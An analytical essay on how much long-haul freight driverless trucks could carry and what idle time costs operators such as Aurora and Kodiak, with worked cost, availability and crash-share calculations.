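If a shipment requires 15 hours of highway driving and 2 hours of urban driving, the driver spends one hour leaving the city and ten on the highway, then rests for ten hours. The next day, the driver finishes the last five highway hours and spends an hour delivering the load. Counting the rest as highway time, the shipment takes 25 highway operator-hours and 2 urban ones. The highway share is 25/27, or 93%, of operator-hours, compared with 15/17, or 88%, of driving time.

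Counting drivers' rest time makes sense for estimating how many drivers the industry needs, because a resting driver cannot haul another load. It makes less sense for estimating wages, because trucking companies commonly pay long-haul drivers by the mile.

A rest can also fall just before the last urban leg. On a trip with 20.5 highway hours, the driver would reach the destination city with half an hour of legal driving left and an hour still to drive. Under the dissertation's description, this second rest is urban, which gives 30.5 highway hours and 12 urban hours, a highway share of 72%. But the printed formula divides the remaining highway hours by 11 before taking the remainder, so it almost never counts a rest as urban. It gives 30.5 highway hours and 2 urban hours here, a share of 94%. If the researchers' software contains the same error, their total is too high, probably by about three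 percentage points. Assuming an even spread of trip lengths, the error would affect only about one in eleven multi-day trips with two urban hours.

To get from single shipments to a national share, the researchers weighted each one by the number of similar shipments it represents, *n*ᵢ, and by its weight, *W*ᵢ:

highway share = Σ *O*ₕ,ᵢ *n*ᵢ *W*ᵢ / Σ (*O*ₕ,ᵢ + *O*ᵤ,ᵢ) *n*ᵢ *W*ᵢ

A two-ton shipment thus counts as a tenth of a 20-ton truckload. This is reasonable for steel or canned food, but crisps or mattresses can fill a trailer long before it reaches its weight limit, so the method counts too few hours for them. It also leaves out trucks returning empty, which also need a driver.

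### How far to trust the 10% and the 94%

The scenarios use states and seasons as a proxy for weather. Driving through a July thunderstorm in Ohio counts as inside the domain from the second scenario onwards, while driving there on a dry December afternoon counts as outside it until a later scenario. The South gets little snow but plenty of rain. For a truck with Aurora's launch limits on rain and darkness, 10% is too high even if it can use every southern highway.

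The 50 mph rule is a loose definition of a highway. A rural road with traffic lights and farm entrances can average more than 50 mph, but a truck designed for interstates could not use it. *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2021) used long-haul orders, averaging 431 miles per trip, from Ryder, a company that runs truck fleets for other businesses. Interstates and US highways made up 65% of the distance, and adding state highways raised this to 87%. Many US and state highways have junctions with crossing traffic, so an interstate-only truck could have driven less than 65% of those miles.

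National data support the same conclusion. Combination trucks, meaning tractors with trailers, drove 57% of their miles on interstates in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's yearly tables, *Highway Statistics 2024* (2026). That figure includes local deliveries, so the share for long-haul trips is probably higher. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with 94% unless the 94% includes drivers' rest and every fast road.

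The locations are approximate too. The survey gives a metropolitan area at both ends for shipments that make up only 37% of the ton-miles (tons multiplied by miles). For another 57%, the researchers placed at least one end at the centre of the part of its state outside the listed metropolitan areas. For the last 6%, they used proportions from an older freight dataset and fixed speeds of 55 and 25 mph. They also treated each known metropolitan area as a single point at its centre. Many warehouses are near a highway on the edge of a city, so this probably makes some urban legs too long. A point in the middle of rural Nevada could cause an error in either direction.

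The 94% also refers only to shipments of more than 150 miles. In 2022, 56.4% of all freight tonnage travelled less than 50 miles, according to the Census Bureau (2025). The share of all truck driving that highway automation could cover is therefore much smaller than 94%. The bureau's survey excludes farms and most retailers, and it covers the domestic part of an import's journey only if the goods pass through a business in the sample.

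The Census Bureau released the individual records of the 2022 survey in January 2026, so researchers can now repeat the calculation with newer data. Total tonnage hardly changed between 2017 and 2022, so there is little reason to expect a very different result. But a direct comparison would need care. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *CFS Area File 2012-2022* lists a different distance measure for 2022, labelled GCD, which presumably stands for great-circle distance. Great-circle distances are shorter than road distances, so a shipment that travelled 160 miles by road might fall below a 150-mile cut-off. The 2022 survey is also the first to count goods that customers collect themselves as a separate category, which made up 11.4% of the tonnage.

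The list of testing states has become outdated faster than the freight data. The first scenario reflects a time when companies tested mainly in Florida, Texas and Arizona. California has since begun to issue permits for heavy trucks, as Lockridge reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026). A new estimate should start from the routes and conditions in companies' published domains and use hourly weather data for each route.

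Even so, the study's comparison of scenarios is useful. The same hub system covers a tenth of long-haul hours or nearly all of them, depending on where and when the trucks can run. Errors of a few percentage points in the urban legs are small compared with that difference.

The researchers also interviewed truck drivers and people in the industry. The drivers saw no major barrier to automating highway driving, though several mentioned bad weather, missing lane markings and lost satellite signals. They did few repairs themselves and usually called for help when something broke. That supports treating highway hours as almost entirely driving, but the sample was small and was not meant to represent the whole industry.

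### Where the hubs are

The calculation treats every mile above 50 mph as eligible, which in effect assumes there is a hub wherever a truck reaches that speed. A real truck may have to drive past its nearest highway entrance to reach a hub, or even go in the wrong direction.

*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023), a later study of Ryder's orders, gave the hubs locations. Its main design has 100 of them, placed at existing truck stops. For each load, the model chooses the two hubs that minimise

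*c*(origin, first hub) + (1 − γ) × *c*(first hub, second hub) + *c*(second hub, destination)

where *c* is the cost of driving each leg with a human and γ is the discount for driving it without one. The researchers set γ at 40%.

Suppose a trip through one pair of hubs has 30 miles with a human driver, 370 without and 20 more with one. Through another pair, the same trip has 10, 410 and 10. If a mile costs $1 with a driver and $0.60 without, the first route costs 30 + 0.6 × 370 + 20 = $272, and the second costs $266. The model therefore assigns the trip to the second route, although it is ten miles longer, and the driverless share of the distance rises from 88% to 95%. With no discount for driverless miles, the model would use the shorter route. The eligible share in a hub system therefore depends on the expected saving as well as the roads.

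Each load also has to change trucks. The 2023 study allows 30 minutes each for loading and unloading a driverless truck, so a one-hour highway leg that needed both would take two hours. Mohan therefore put trips of more than 500 miles in a separate scenario. He judged that driverless trucks might pay on trips as short as about 100 miles, but that hauliers would probably start with trips a human cannot finish in a day. How long a trip must be to pay depends on the running cost of the hubs.

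### Why the whole trip has to qualify

A driverless truck can complete a trip only if every part of the trip is inside its domain. Suppose a route has ten segments, and each is inside the domain 95% of the time. If the segments are independent, the chance that all ten qualify at once is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each of a trip's ten segments is eligible 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 60% of trips are eligible. If the segments always qualify or fail together, 95% of trips are eligible. The lowest possible share is 50%, which occurs when the ineligible 5% always falls at a different time on each segment, so that some part of the route is ineligible half the time.

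Real conditions fall between these cases. One rain front may put several segments outside the domain at once. If the route crosses two independent weather regions with five segments each, 0.95², or about 90%, of trips are eligible. Lane closures overlap much less. Suppose the weather is acceptable along the whole route 95% of the time, and each segment separately has a 1% chance of a closure the truck cannot handle. Then 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 86%, of trips are eligible, and closures rule out more trips than rain does.

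An analyst who has only the average for each segment can therefore give only a range. To narrow it, the analyst needs records of the whole route at the same moment or, better, of each segment at the time the truck would reach it. A shower at the far end of the route doesn't matter if the road has dried before the truck arrives.

Time limits also reduce the share of eligible trips. The imaginary sunny-highway truck needs four hours to cover its 240 miles at 60 mph, so on a winter day with ten hours of usable light it has to leave in the first six. A 500-mile trip takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, so the truck would have to leave in the first 100 minutes. That window is only 7% of the day, although daylight lasts for 42% of it. A daylight-only domain therefore suits short trips best, even though hubs are most attractive for long ones. A haulier could stop the truck overnight at a hub along the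 way, but would then lose much of the time saved by not having a driver who needs rest.

Very few of Ryder's orders can have run from door to door on interstates, so an interstate-only truck could serve almost none of them without hubs. If the truck runs between hubs, only that leg has to lie inside the domain. A private car at Level 2 or 3 doesn't need the whole trip to lie inside the domain, so the share of driving hours is the right measure for it.

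Some loads can wait a few hours, so a failed condition doesn't always mean a lost trip. Measured weather downtime is a better guide to that delay than a count of trips.

### Miles, hours, trips and revenue

The eligible share for the same domain can vary greatly depending on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a driverless taxi company receives 100 ride requests. Ninety are for city rides of 3 miles, which take 15 minutes and cost $12 each. Ten are for airport rides of 20 miles, which require a freeway, take 30 minutes and cost $60 each. The table gives the eligible share in different units if the cars cannot use freeways.

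| Unit | City rides | Airport rides | Eligible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Hours with a passenger | 22.5 | 5 | 82% |
| Revenue | $1,080 | $600 | 64% |
| Miles | 270 | 200 | 57% |

For financial planning, the 64% figure is more useful than the 90% of trips that the company could truthfully report to investors. The excluded airport rides bring in $120 an hour, compared with $48 for city rides. Even if city demand keeps every car busy, the company loses $72 in revenue for each hour a car would otherwise have spent on airport rides.

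The share of trips helps in judging how many customers a service can satisfy. If a service excludes the airport, a person who takes one airport ride a month may keep another app for that ride, and then use it for city rides as well. Hours determine how many vehicles and drivers a fleet needs. Miles are the natural unit for energy, tyres and crash rates. Governments publish mileage data, so analysts tend to use miles even where hours or revenue would be better.

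Even a share of hours does not measure profit. Mohan cites estimates that labour is roughly 40% of the cost of trucking. At that share, automating 94% of operator-hours would save at most about 38% of the cost, and automating 10% would save about 4%. In the worked shipment, a driver paid by the mile receives nothing extra for the ten-hour rest, so the saving depends on the highway's share of paid driving, which is closer to 88% than 93%. A haulier would still have to subtract the cost of the automated system and add the benefit of a truck that does not stop for its driver to rest. A share of revenue does not measure profit either, because an excluded trip may be expensive to serve as well as lucrative.

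The value of the goods is a poor substitute for a haulier's revenue. Trucks carried 68.1% of American freight by weight in 2022 but 73.5% by value, according to the Census Bureau. A trailer of phones is worth far more than a trailer of gravel, but the haulier doesn't earn proportionally more for carrying it.

### Shares of crashes

The share of crashes that happen inside a domain helps estimate how much harm the system could prevent. It can differ greatly from the share of miles, because some conditions have more crashes per mile than others.

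| Condition | Vehicles | Share of miles | Share of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstates | Large trucks | 43% | 25% |
| Night | All | About 25% | 50% |
| Rain, sleet or snow | All | About 6% | 8% |
| April to September | All | 52% | 52% |

All crash figures are for 2024. The interstate row combines miles from FHWA with crashes from NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026). It uses 43% rather than 57% as the interstate share of miles because the crash count includes smaller trucks without trailers, which spend less of their time on interstates. Per mile, large trucks are involved in fatal crashes on interstates less than half as often as on other roads. If driverless trucks took over all interstate trucking and prevented every fatal crash there, three-quarters of fatal large-truck crashes would remain.

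Even a quarter is an upper limit, because four-fifths of the large trucks in fatal crashes collided with at least one other vehicle, and a driverless truck cannot prevent all the mistakes of other drivers. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 30%, but it counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways that are not interstates.

The figures for night are less exact. FHWA's *Nighttime Visibility Overview* puts about a quarter of travel after dark, but the main national travel survey doesn't record whether a trip took place in the light. The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) therefore approximates night travel with trips that began between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission used the same hours for state roads and also found that they accounted for a quarter of the miles, and for almost half of the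 fatal crashes. In June, though, much of the traffic between 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. is in daylight.

Night accounts for about half of the hours in a year, a quarter of the miles driven and half of the fatal crashes. A daylight-only taxi can therefore serve most of the miles people travel while avoiding the conditions in which half of the fatal crashes happen. That makes the system easier to build but limits how many lives it can save. The balance is different for trucks because 62% of deaths in large-truck crashes occur between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., compared with 43% of deaths in other crashes, according to IIHS.

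No agency counts the miles that people drive in rain, so the table's 6% is an estimate. NHTSA recorded rain, sleet or snow in 2,820 of 36,297 fatal crashes, or 7.8%. A study of more than 125,000 fatal crashes, described in Augusta Free Press' *Even light rain increases the risk of traffic fatalities, study finds*, found that they are 34% more likely during precipitation. If the risk per mile rises by the same amount, the share of miles in precipitation, *r*, satisfies

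1.34*r* / (1.34*r* + 1 − *r*) = 0.078

which gives *r* ≈ 0.06. The study used data from 2006 to 2011 and relied on weather records, while the 2024 count depends on what police wrote down. Police may miss light drizzle, so the true share could be higher.

The estimate also depends on which crashes are counted. FHWA attributes about 12% of all crashes between 2019 and 2023 to bad weather, including fog, dust and strong crosswinds. Rain, snow and other bad weather accounted for 9% of fatal crashes in 2024. Bad weather may make crashes more frequent but, because drivers often slow down, less deadly. An insurer interested in repair bills would therefore give more weight to a system's ability to drive in rain than someone counting deaths would.

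The last row of the table suggests that season is a poor proxy for danger. April to September has 52% of the miles and 52% of the fatal crashes, so a domain limited to those months would exclude most of the snow but would not have a lower rate of fatal crashes per mile.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what the sunny-highway specification would cover if it applied to every interstate. Interstates carry 57% of combination-truck miles, about 75% of travel is in daylight, and about 94% is free of rain and snow. Multiplying the three gives

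0.57 × 0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 0.40

or 40% of the miles. The same calculation for fatal crashes involving large trucks uses 25% for interstates, 62% for daytime and 92% for weather without rain or snow, and gives about 14%.

Multiplying assumes that the conditions are independent. In NHTSA's counts for 2024, 45% of fatal crashes happened in daylight and 87% in normal weather. If light and weather were independent, 39% would have happened in both daylight and normal weather, and the actual share was 40%. Road type and time of day may be more closely related, because trucks on long interstate trips may drive more at night than other traffic. In that case the true share of miles would be below 40%.

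The specification's other limits, such as those on wind and wet roads, lower the 40% further. The 40% is also a share of miles, and many of the qualifying miles belong to trips that include some rain or darkness, so the share of complete trips would be smaller.

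## What idle hours cost a driverless truck fleet

The eligible share measures how much freight a driverless truck could carry. A fleet's profit also depends on availability, the fraction of time a truck is both permitted and able to operate.

A small domain can keep a fleet busy. Aurora estimated in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its addressable market would reach 3.6 billion vehicle miles once it had opened seven more routes. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would cover only 40 million miles, or about 1% of that. The sunny-highway specification covers a much larger share of trucking, up to 40% of combination-truck miles, but its trucks have to sit idle every night and whenever the road is wet.

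### Cost per mile

A truck costs money whether or not it moves. Its owner pays for the vehicle, the sensors and computers, insurance, terminals and remote staff, and has to recover those costs from the miles the truck does drive:

cost per mile = *F* / (*M* × *A*) + *v*

*F* is the yearly fixed cost, *M* is the number of miles the truck could drive in a year, *A* is its availability, and *v* is the variable cost per mile, mainly fuel, tyres and repairs.

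The table uses illustrative values of $150,000 for *F*, 200,000 miles for *M* and $0.90 for *v*. Aurora assumes at least 200,000 miles per truck in its plans, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Evercore ISI's Autonomous, ADAS & AI Forum summary*. The last column assumes customers pay $2 a mile.

| Availability | Miles a year | Fixed cost per mile | Total cost per mile | Yearly profit per truck |
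|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200,000 | $0.75 | $1.65 | $70,000 |
| 60% | 120,000 | $1.25 | $2.15 | −$18,000 |
| 30% | 60,000 | $2.50 | $3.40 | −$84,000 |

At $2 a mile, the truck breaks even at an availability of 68%. Raising availability from 30% to 60% saves $1.25 a mile, but raising it from 60% to 90% saves only $0.42.

The formula counts every lost hour as lost miles, which overstates the loss if the truck has time to spare. At 60 mph, 200,000 miles take 3,333 hours, or 38% of a year. The rest of the year goes to loading, refuelling, maintenance and waiting for freight. A truck kept idle by rain on Tuesday may be able to haul the same load on Wednesday night. If it recovers a quarter of the miles it loses at 60% availability, it drives 140,000 miles and its cost falls from $2.15 to $1.97 a mile. However, customers whose loads can't wait will hire another carrier.

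### Two prices, and who pays for idle time

The $2 price is close to Aurora's target. On a call with investors on 29 July, chief financial officer David Maday gave a target of "$2 plus" a mile when Aurora supplies the truck and hauls the load (*AUR Q2 2026 Earnings*, 2026). The target is "85 cents plus" if the customer owns the truck and pays Aurora only for the driving.

Trucking costs an average of about $2.26 a mile, according to a 2025 survey by the American Transportation Research Institute that Trucking Dive cites. If Aurora could charge that much, the truck in the example would break even at 55% availability.

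Maday said that 200 trucks would bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. At $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, so the projection holds only if weather rarely stops the trucks or they can make up the lost miles. If they were available 60% of the time and couldn't make up the lost miles, the fleet would bring in $48 million.

Aurora bears the whole cost of an idle truck when it provides the full service, but shares that cost with the haulier when it sells only the driving. Suppose a haulier pays $60,000 a year for a truck. If availability falls from 100% to 60%, the truck's cost rises from $0.30 to $0.50 a mile, though the haulier pays no driving fee while it is parked. Aurora's income from the truck falls from $170,000 to $102,000 a year, while many of its costs, such as remote staff and software development, stay the same. A per-mile fee therefore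 gives the developer a strong reason to keep other companies' trucks moving.

### Aurora's expansion since 2025

Aurora began in spring 2025 with one route and few permitted hours, then widened its domain in steps. The truck counts and cumulative mileages in the table come from Truckers News' *Aurora now making driverless Houston to Dallas runs at night* (2025), Trucking Dive (2025) and Aurora's reports to investors.

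| Date | Added to the domain | Trucks | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Night driving between Dallas and Houston | 3 | 20,000 by the end of June |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, westbound only | 5 | Over 100,000 |
| February 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind; El Paso to Fort Worth; routes to and from Phoenix | 10 in December, then fewer | Over 250,000 in January |
| July 2026 | Trips between a sand mine and a customer's yard in West Texas | About 25 | Nearly 440,000 by the end of June |

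Aurora's estimate that night driving more than doubled a truck's potential use is plausible. Suppose the Dallas–Houston trip takes four hours and each turnaround takes 45 minutes. In 12 hours of daylight the truck can complete two trips, since a third would bring the total to 13.5 hours. In 24 hours it can complete five. The extra trips bring in revenue only if there is freight to haul at 3 a.m. and someone to receive it.

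The El Paso route is 600 miles, or about ten hours of driving, which leaves a human driver little margin under the 11-hour limit. Aurora at first approved only the westbound direction (*AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). A truck that drives itself to El Paso but needs a human driver for the return is driverless for only half of its round trip, and the haulier has to get a driver to El Paso. Aurora added the eastbound direction with its February release.

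That release also added the weather conditions. *Aurora expands driverless truck operations across the Sun Belt* (Awan, 2026) reports that this followed more than four million tests. The release opened a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which takes at least 15 hours to drive. A lone human driver would need 25 hours, including the ten-hour rest. Aurora said in 2025 that its trucks could halve the time on this route. By this calculation the saving is 40%, though counting a human's shorter breaks would raise it slightly.

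### What "40% of the time" means

Aurora says weather "constrained our driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time" in 2025. Awan uses the word "limited". Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) makes the stronger claim that weather "sidelined" the fleet 40% of the time.

Aurora's wording does not support that stronger reading. A truck that leaves three hours late because of fog is constrained but not idle for the day, and one that makes the trip with a human driver still earns revenue. If Aurora's trucks drove half their usual miles during the affected time, they lost 20% of their miles, and the cost in the example would be $1.84 a mile instead of $2.15.

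Even so, 40% is high given that only about 6% of American driving takes place in rain, sleet or snow. Aurora's figure covers all bad weather, including wind and fog. A shower near Houston can also delay a truck in sunny Dallas, and Aurora may have cancelled some trips that would have stayed dry.

In summer 2025, darkness and weather together may have cost far more than either alone. If daylight covers half the hours and the weather is acceptable 60% of the time, a daytime truck can operate only 30% of the time. With the invented figures above, that truck costs $3.40 a mile. Adding night driving lowers the cost to $2.15, and handling all weather as well lowers it to $1.65.

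The February release left some weather limits in place. MarketBeat (2026) reported in March that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, expected that through 2026 the company would keep raising the amount of rain its trucks can handle. In July he said the company wanted them to handle light snow and cold weather too, towards the end of the year.

Aurora's mileage does not show how much the release helped. The trucks drove at least 40,000 driverless miles a month between early October and January, but only about 35,000 a month from then until the end of June. Mileage fell even though the trucks could now drive in rain, probably because Aurora had cut the fleet in early 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for its next hardware. At 200,000 miles a year each, about two trucks could have driven all the driverless miles in that half-year. Aurora was running "a handful" of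 driverless trucks a day in March, so each was driving far less than the plan assumes, probably as much because of testing as because of weather.

### Observers in the cab

For most of its first year, Aurora did not save the driver's wage because an observer still sat in the cab. Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks in Aurora's first fleet, asked for observers to return a couple of weeks after the May 2025 launch, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

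Suppose an observer costs $30 an hour and the truck averages 60 mph. The observer then adds $0.50 a mile, which raises the cost at full availability from $1.65 to $2.15. Losing 40% of the truck's working time to weather adds the same amount in this example. A truck with both problems costs $2.65 a mile, well above the average for trucks with human drivers.

An observer can also delay the truck. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which coordinates truck inspections, told Overdrive that the limits on driving hours apply to a safety driver who may have to take over, but not to an observer who has no interaction with the vehicle. Aurora likewise said that its observers are exempt from the driving limits, but that they hold commercial licences and must follow on-duty rules. The company gives them lunch and toilet breaks.

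These breaks matter little between Dallas and Houston. On a 15-hour trip to Phoenix, however, Aurora has to pay one observer for a very long shift, change observers on the way, or stop the truck while the observer rests. A ten-hour stop would eliminate the time advantage over a human driver. Changing observers keeps the truck moving, but Aurora then needs people waiting along the route and has to get them home.

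In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks from another manufacturer, International, that run without an observer. They made up a handful of the roughly 25 trucks then in operation. The day before Aurora's call with investors, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet. Whether an observer rides aboard therefore depends on the make of the truck. Aurora expects to phase out the Peterbilts and run only International and Volvo trucks by the end of the year. Volvo plans to start driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027.

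Nearly all of the 440,000 driverless miles up to June therefore came before the new trucks entered service. Those miles are evidence of how well the system drives, but they provide little evidence of what it costs to run a truck with nobody in it, because an observer on board can get out and look when a load shifts or a tyre bursts.

### Cheaper hardware and large losses

The new trucks also carry Aurora's second-generation hardware. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes it as designed for a million miles. Aurora expects it to cost less than half as much as the first generation.

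Cheaper hardware saves more per mile on a truck that is often idle. Suppose hardware makes up $50,000 of a truck's $150,000 yearly fixed cost, and Aurora halves the hardware cost. This saves about $0.13 a mile at full availability and $0.21 at 60%. At 60%, the total cost falls from $2.15 to $1.94 a mile, just enough to make the truck profitable if it earns $2 a mile.

If new hardware replaces old every year or two, its cost is better treated as a cost per year, because most of it will be out of date long before it has driven the million miles it is built for. Hardware does not wear out while the truck is parked, so a truck driving 200,000 miles a year would take five years to use it up, and one driving 120,000 would take more than eight. But Aurora is already retiring its first generation, and its supplier plans to start making the third in the second half of 2027.

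Aurora's latest results are still those of a company developing a product. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $3 million and a net loss of $234 million, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It had built more than 20 of the new trucks, which were entering the fleet, but production was about six weeks behind plan. Aurora now expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of February 2027 instead of the end of 2026, and has cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $14–16 million to about $9 million. The company lost $816 million in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and $727 million in the first nine months of 2026.

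Idle trucks account for very little of these losses. Research and development cost $203 million in the third quarter, while providing the service cost $8 million. The service cost more than twice what it earned, which is a better measure of the trucks' finances than the overall losses, although the revenue also includes loads carried with a human operator on board.

Availability will matter more as the fleet grows. If research continues to cost about $812 million a year and each truck earns $70,000, as in the first row of the cost table, Aurora needs about 11,600 trucks to cover that cost, fewer than the 30,000 it hopes to have on the road by the end of 2030. At 60% availability and the original hardware cost, each truck loses money, so adding trucks would increase the loss.

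### Why weather outages hurt more than the average suggests

Trucks break down at different times, but a storm stops all the trucks in a region at once. Two fleets with the same average availability can therefore be worth very different amounts to a shipper.

Suppose a shipper sends 100 loads a day from Dallas to Houston by driverless truck, and each truck is available 90% of the time. If trucks break down independently, about ten loads a day need another truck, and on 99% of days the number is 17 or fewer. If weather grounds them all at once, no loads need another truck on 90% of days, and all 100 do on the other 10%.

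The shipper can pay for human-driven trucks to stand by as backup. At $200 a day each, 17 trucks cost $3,400, or $34 for each of the 100 loads, which is $0.14 a mile over 240 miles. Backup for all 100 loads costs $200 per load, or $0.83 a mile, even though the average number of missed loads is the same. That $0.83 is more than twice the $0.35 a mile that the fully available truck in the cost example earns at a price of $2 a mile.

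Most shippers would not pay for so much standby capacity. They could instead let some loads wait, keep more stock in their warehouses, or hire trucks at short notice. But short-notice trucks are likely to be expensive on a stormy day, when other shippers want them too and human drivers drive more slowly. A grocer with fresh berries cannot wait as long as a supplier of building materials. The driverless fleet also faces a backlog when the weather clears, which it can work through only if its trucks have spare hours.

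Aurora already keeps some spare trucks to fill in during repairs. A few spares work well because only a few trucks are in the workshop on any day. They don't help in a storm, because the limits that stop the working trucks also apply to the spares.

Spreading the fleet over more regions makes it less likely that bad weather will stop every truck at once. If half the trucks work in each of two regions, and each region has bad weather on 10% of days independently of the other, the whole fleet stops on only 1% of days. A shipper in the region with the storm still gets no trucks. Four of the five city pairs Aurora listed in February begin or end in Dallas or Fort Worth, so one storm there can disrupt most of its network.

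Human drivers already on the payroll can provide some of the backup. McLane, a distributor that ran a supervised pilot with Aurora, used Aurora's trucks for the highway leg and its own drivers for local deliveries, according to Trucking Dive. Such a company could move some of those drivers to the highway when the driverless trucks can't run, though the local deliveries would then be late. A shipper that had let all its drivers go wouldn't have this option.

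The problem grows with the number of driverless trucks. If 25 trucks stop in Texas, brokers can easily find 25 others. Aurora plans to have more than 1,000 in operation by the end of 2027, and if most of them worked the same few highways, a single weather front could leave hundreds of loads without a truck. There would also be fewer human drivers by then if driverless trucks had taken over much of their regular work.

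Customers seem to care whether driverless trucks can run in bad weather. Quartr lists reliable operation in all conditions among the things they want from Aurora, and Urmson described handling more rain as important for customer reliability. Aurora reports that 100% of its driverless loads have arrived on time, but that figure may leave out loads it gave to human drivers because of a bad forecast.

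### Kodiak's start on private roads

Kodiak first removed people from its trucks on private industrial roads. At the end of June 2026, it had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Aurora's trucks without observers entered service only in July.

Private roads make idle time easier to avoid in some ways. One company can control who uses the road and when roadwork happens. Traffic is light and slow, which makes stopping in lane less dangerous, so the operator can send trucks out even when the forecast is doubtful. But the trucks all work in the same weather, so a storm over the oilfield can stop the whole fleet.

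Removing the driver also saves more per mile at low speed. A driver who costs $30 an hour adds $1.50 to each mile at 20 mph but only $0.50 at 60 mph. An oilfield that works around the clock has freight ready at any hour, so night driving is useful immediately. The market is smaller, though, because most freight moves on public roads.

Aurora also serves the same oilfields, hauling sand for Detmar Logistics over a 60-mile route that is 80% Interstate 20 and the rest surface streets. Before the service started, Aurora said the trucks would run for more than 20 hours a day and effectively double Detmar's capacity. Short trips with constant demand suit a truck that needs no driver rest breaks, provided that loading does not take up too much of each cycle.

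Kodiak now wants to move onto highways, and planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026. It measures its progress by the share of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers materially complete, which rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August. At that pace, Kodiak would reach 100% in about January 2027, slightly later than planned, though the last items may go faster or slower than the earlier ones. Kodiak said it had scheduled all the remaining work, mostly final checks of the engineering.

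The 93% is Kodiak's own judgement of how much of the argument is ready, not the share of highway conditions the truck can handle. The oilfield service has tested Kodiak's hardware, maintenance and dispatching without a person on board, which Aurora had barely done before July 2026. It offers much less evidence about braking from 65 mph in the rain or finding a usable shoulder. Aurora has far more experience of running a public highway service and losing working hours to Texas weather. No one can compare the two companies' costs per mile until Kodiak establishes how often its own trucks can run on the highway.

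## When it pays to handle the remaining conditions

Parking a truck whenever it snows costs its operator money, but so does making the truck able to drive in snow. The engineering costs about the same for ten trucks as for ten thousand, while the gain from driving in snow grows with each truck. A condition can therefore be worth adding for a large fleet even if it wouldn't be for a small one.

### The break-even fleet

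Most of the gain comes from miles that the trucks could not drive before. Customers may also pay more for the existing miles, because the service has become more dependable, and the operator can keep fewer human-driven trucks on standby. In return, the operator has to pay once for engineering and validation, and then every year for extra hardware on each vehicle and for the crashes it expects in harder conditions. The smallest fleet for which this pays is

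*N* = *rK* / (*g* − *h* − *l*)

where *K* is the one-off cost, *r* is the yearly return that investors require on it, *g* is the yearly gain per truck, *h* is the yearly hardware cost per truck, and *l* is the expected yearly liability per truck.

Suppose engineering and validation cost $200 million and investors require a 10% return, or $20 million a year. If each truck can drive 80,000 more miles a year and earns $0.30 on each extra mile, it brings in another $24,000 a year. Covering the $20 million would then take about 830 trucks, before hardware and liability. The table adds the other items one at a time, again with invented figures.

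| Item | Yearly value per truck | Break-even fleet so far |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 added miles at $0.30 | +$24,000 | 833 |
| Heated and self-cleaning sensors | −$4,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected crash costs of $0.05 per added mile | −$4,000 | 1,250 |
| $0.05 more per mile on 120,000 existing miles, for reliability | +$6,000 | 909 |
| One standby truck fewer for every ten, at $200 a day | +$7,300 | 683 |

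The $0.30 figure is conservative. The truck in the earlier cost example earned $1.10 on each extra mile after fuel, tyres and repairs, because its fixed costs were already covered. At $1.10, about 230 trucks would be enough in the first row. But if several companies learn to drive in the same weather, competition will lower the price and customers will get much of the gain.

Charging 10% a year assumes that the engineering never goes out of date. If the company has to recover the $200 million with interest in five years, it needs about $53 million a year, and the fleet in the last row grows from 683 trucks to 1,800.

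The 80,000 miles, the difference between 60% and 100% availability for a truck that could drive 200,000 miles a year, are also a lot to gain from one condition. Handling snow alone would add far less in Texas. If snow stops a truck on three days a year, the truck loses about 1,600 miles, worth $490, and the operator would need about 41,000 trucks to justify the same spending. On a northern route with 40 days of snow, about 3,000 trucks would be enough.

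An hour of bad weather may bring in more or less revenue than an average hour. Light snow can increase demand for taxis because fewer people want to walk or wait for a bus, but a severe storm can nearly eliminate it. When Waymo paused its Bay Area service in November 2026, officials had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, ABC News reported, so the company probably lost fewer rides than it would have on a normal day. Handling the first few inches of snow is therefore likely to be a better investment than handling blizzards, which are also harder to drive in.

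### Copying the easy domain

A small fleet usually does better by expanding to new places with the same easy conditions. Suppose an operator with 100 trucks can spend $200 million on handling bad weather or $5 million on opening another dry route, and the annual cost of each is 10% of that spending. With the gain in the table's last row, the weather project brings in $2.9 million a year and costs $20 million. The dry route costs $0.5 million a year and brings in $1 million if it adds 50 trucks that each earn $20,000 after their own costs. An operator with 2,000 trucks would gain $59 million a year from the weather project, and it may have few good dry routes left.

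Copying works only if the easy domain already makes money. In the earlier cost example, a truck with 60% availability lost $18,000 a year, and a second route like the first would have doubled the loss. A company in that position has to find drier places, charge more, or ask investors to pay for handling harder conditions before the fleet earns enough to cover it.

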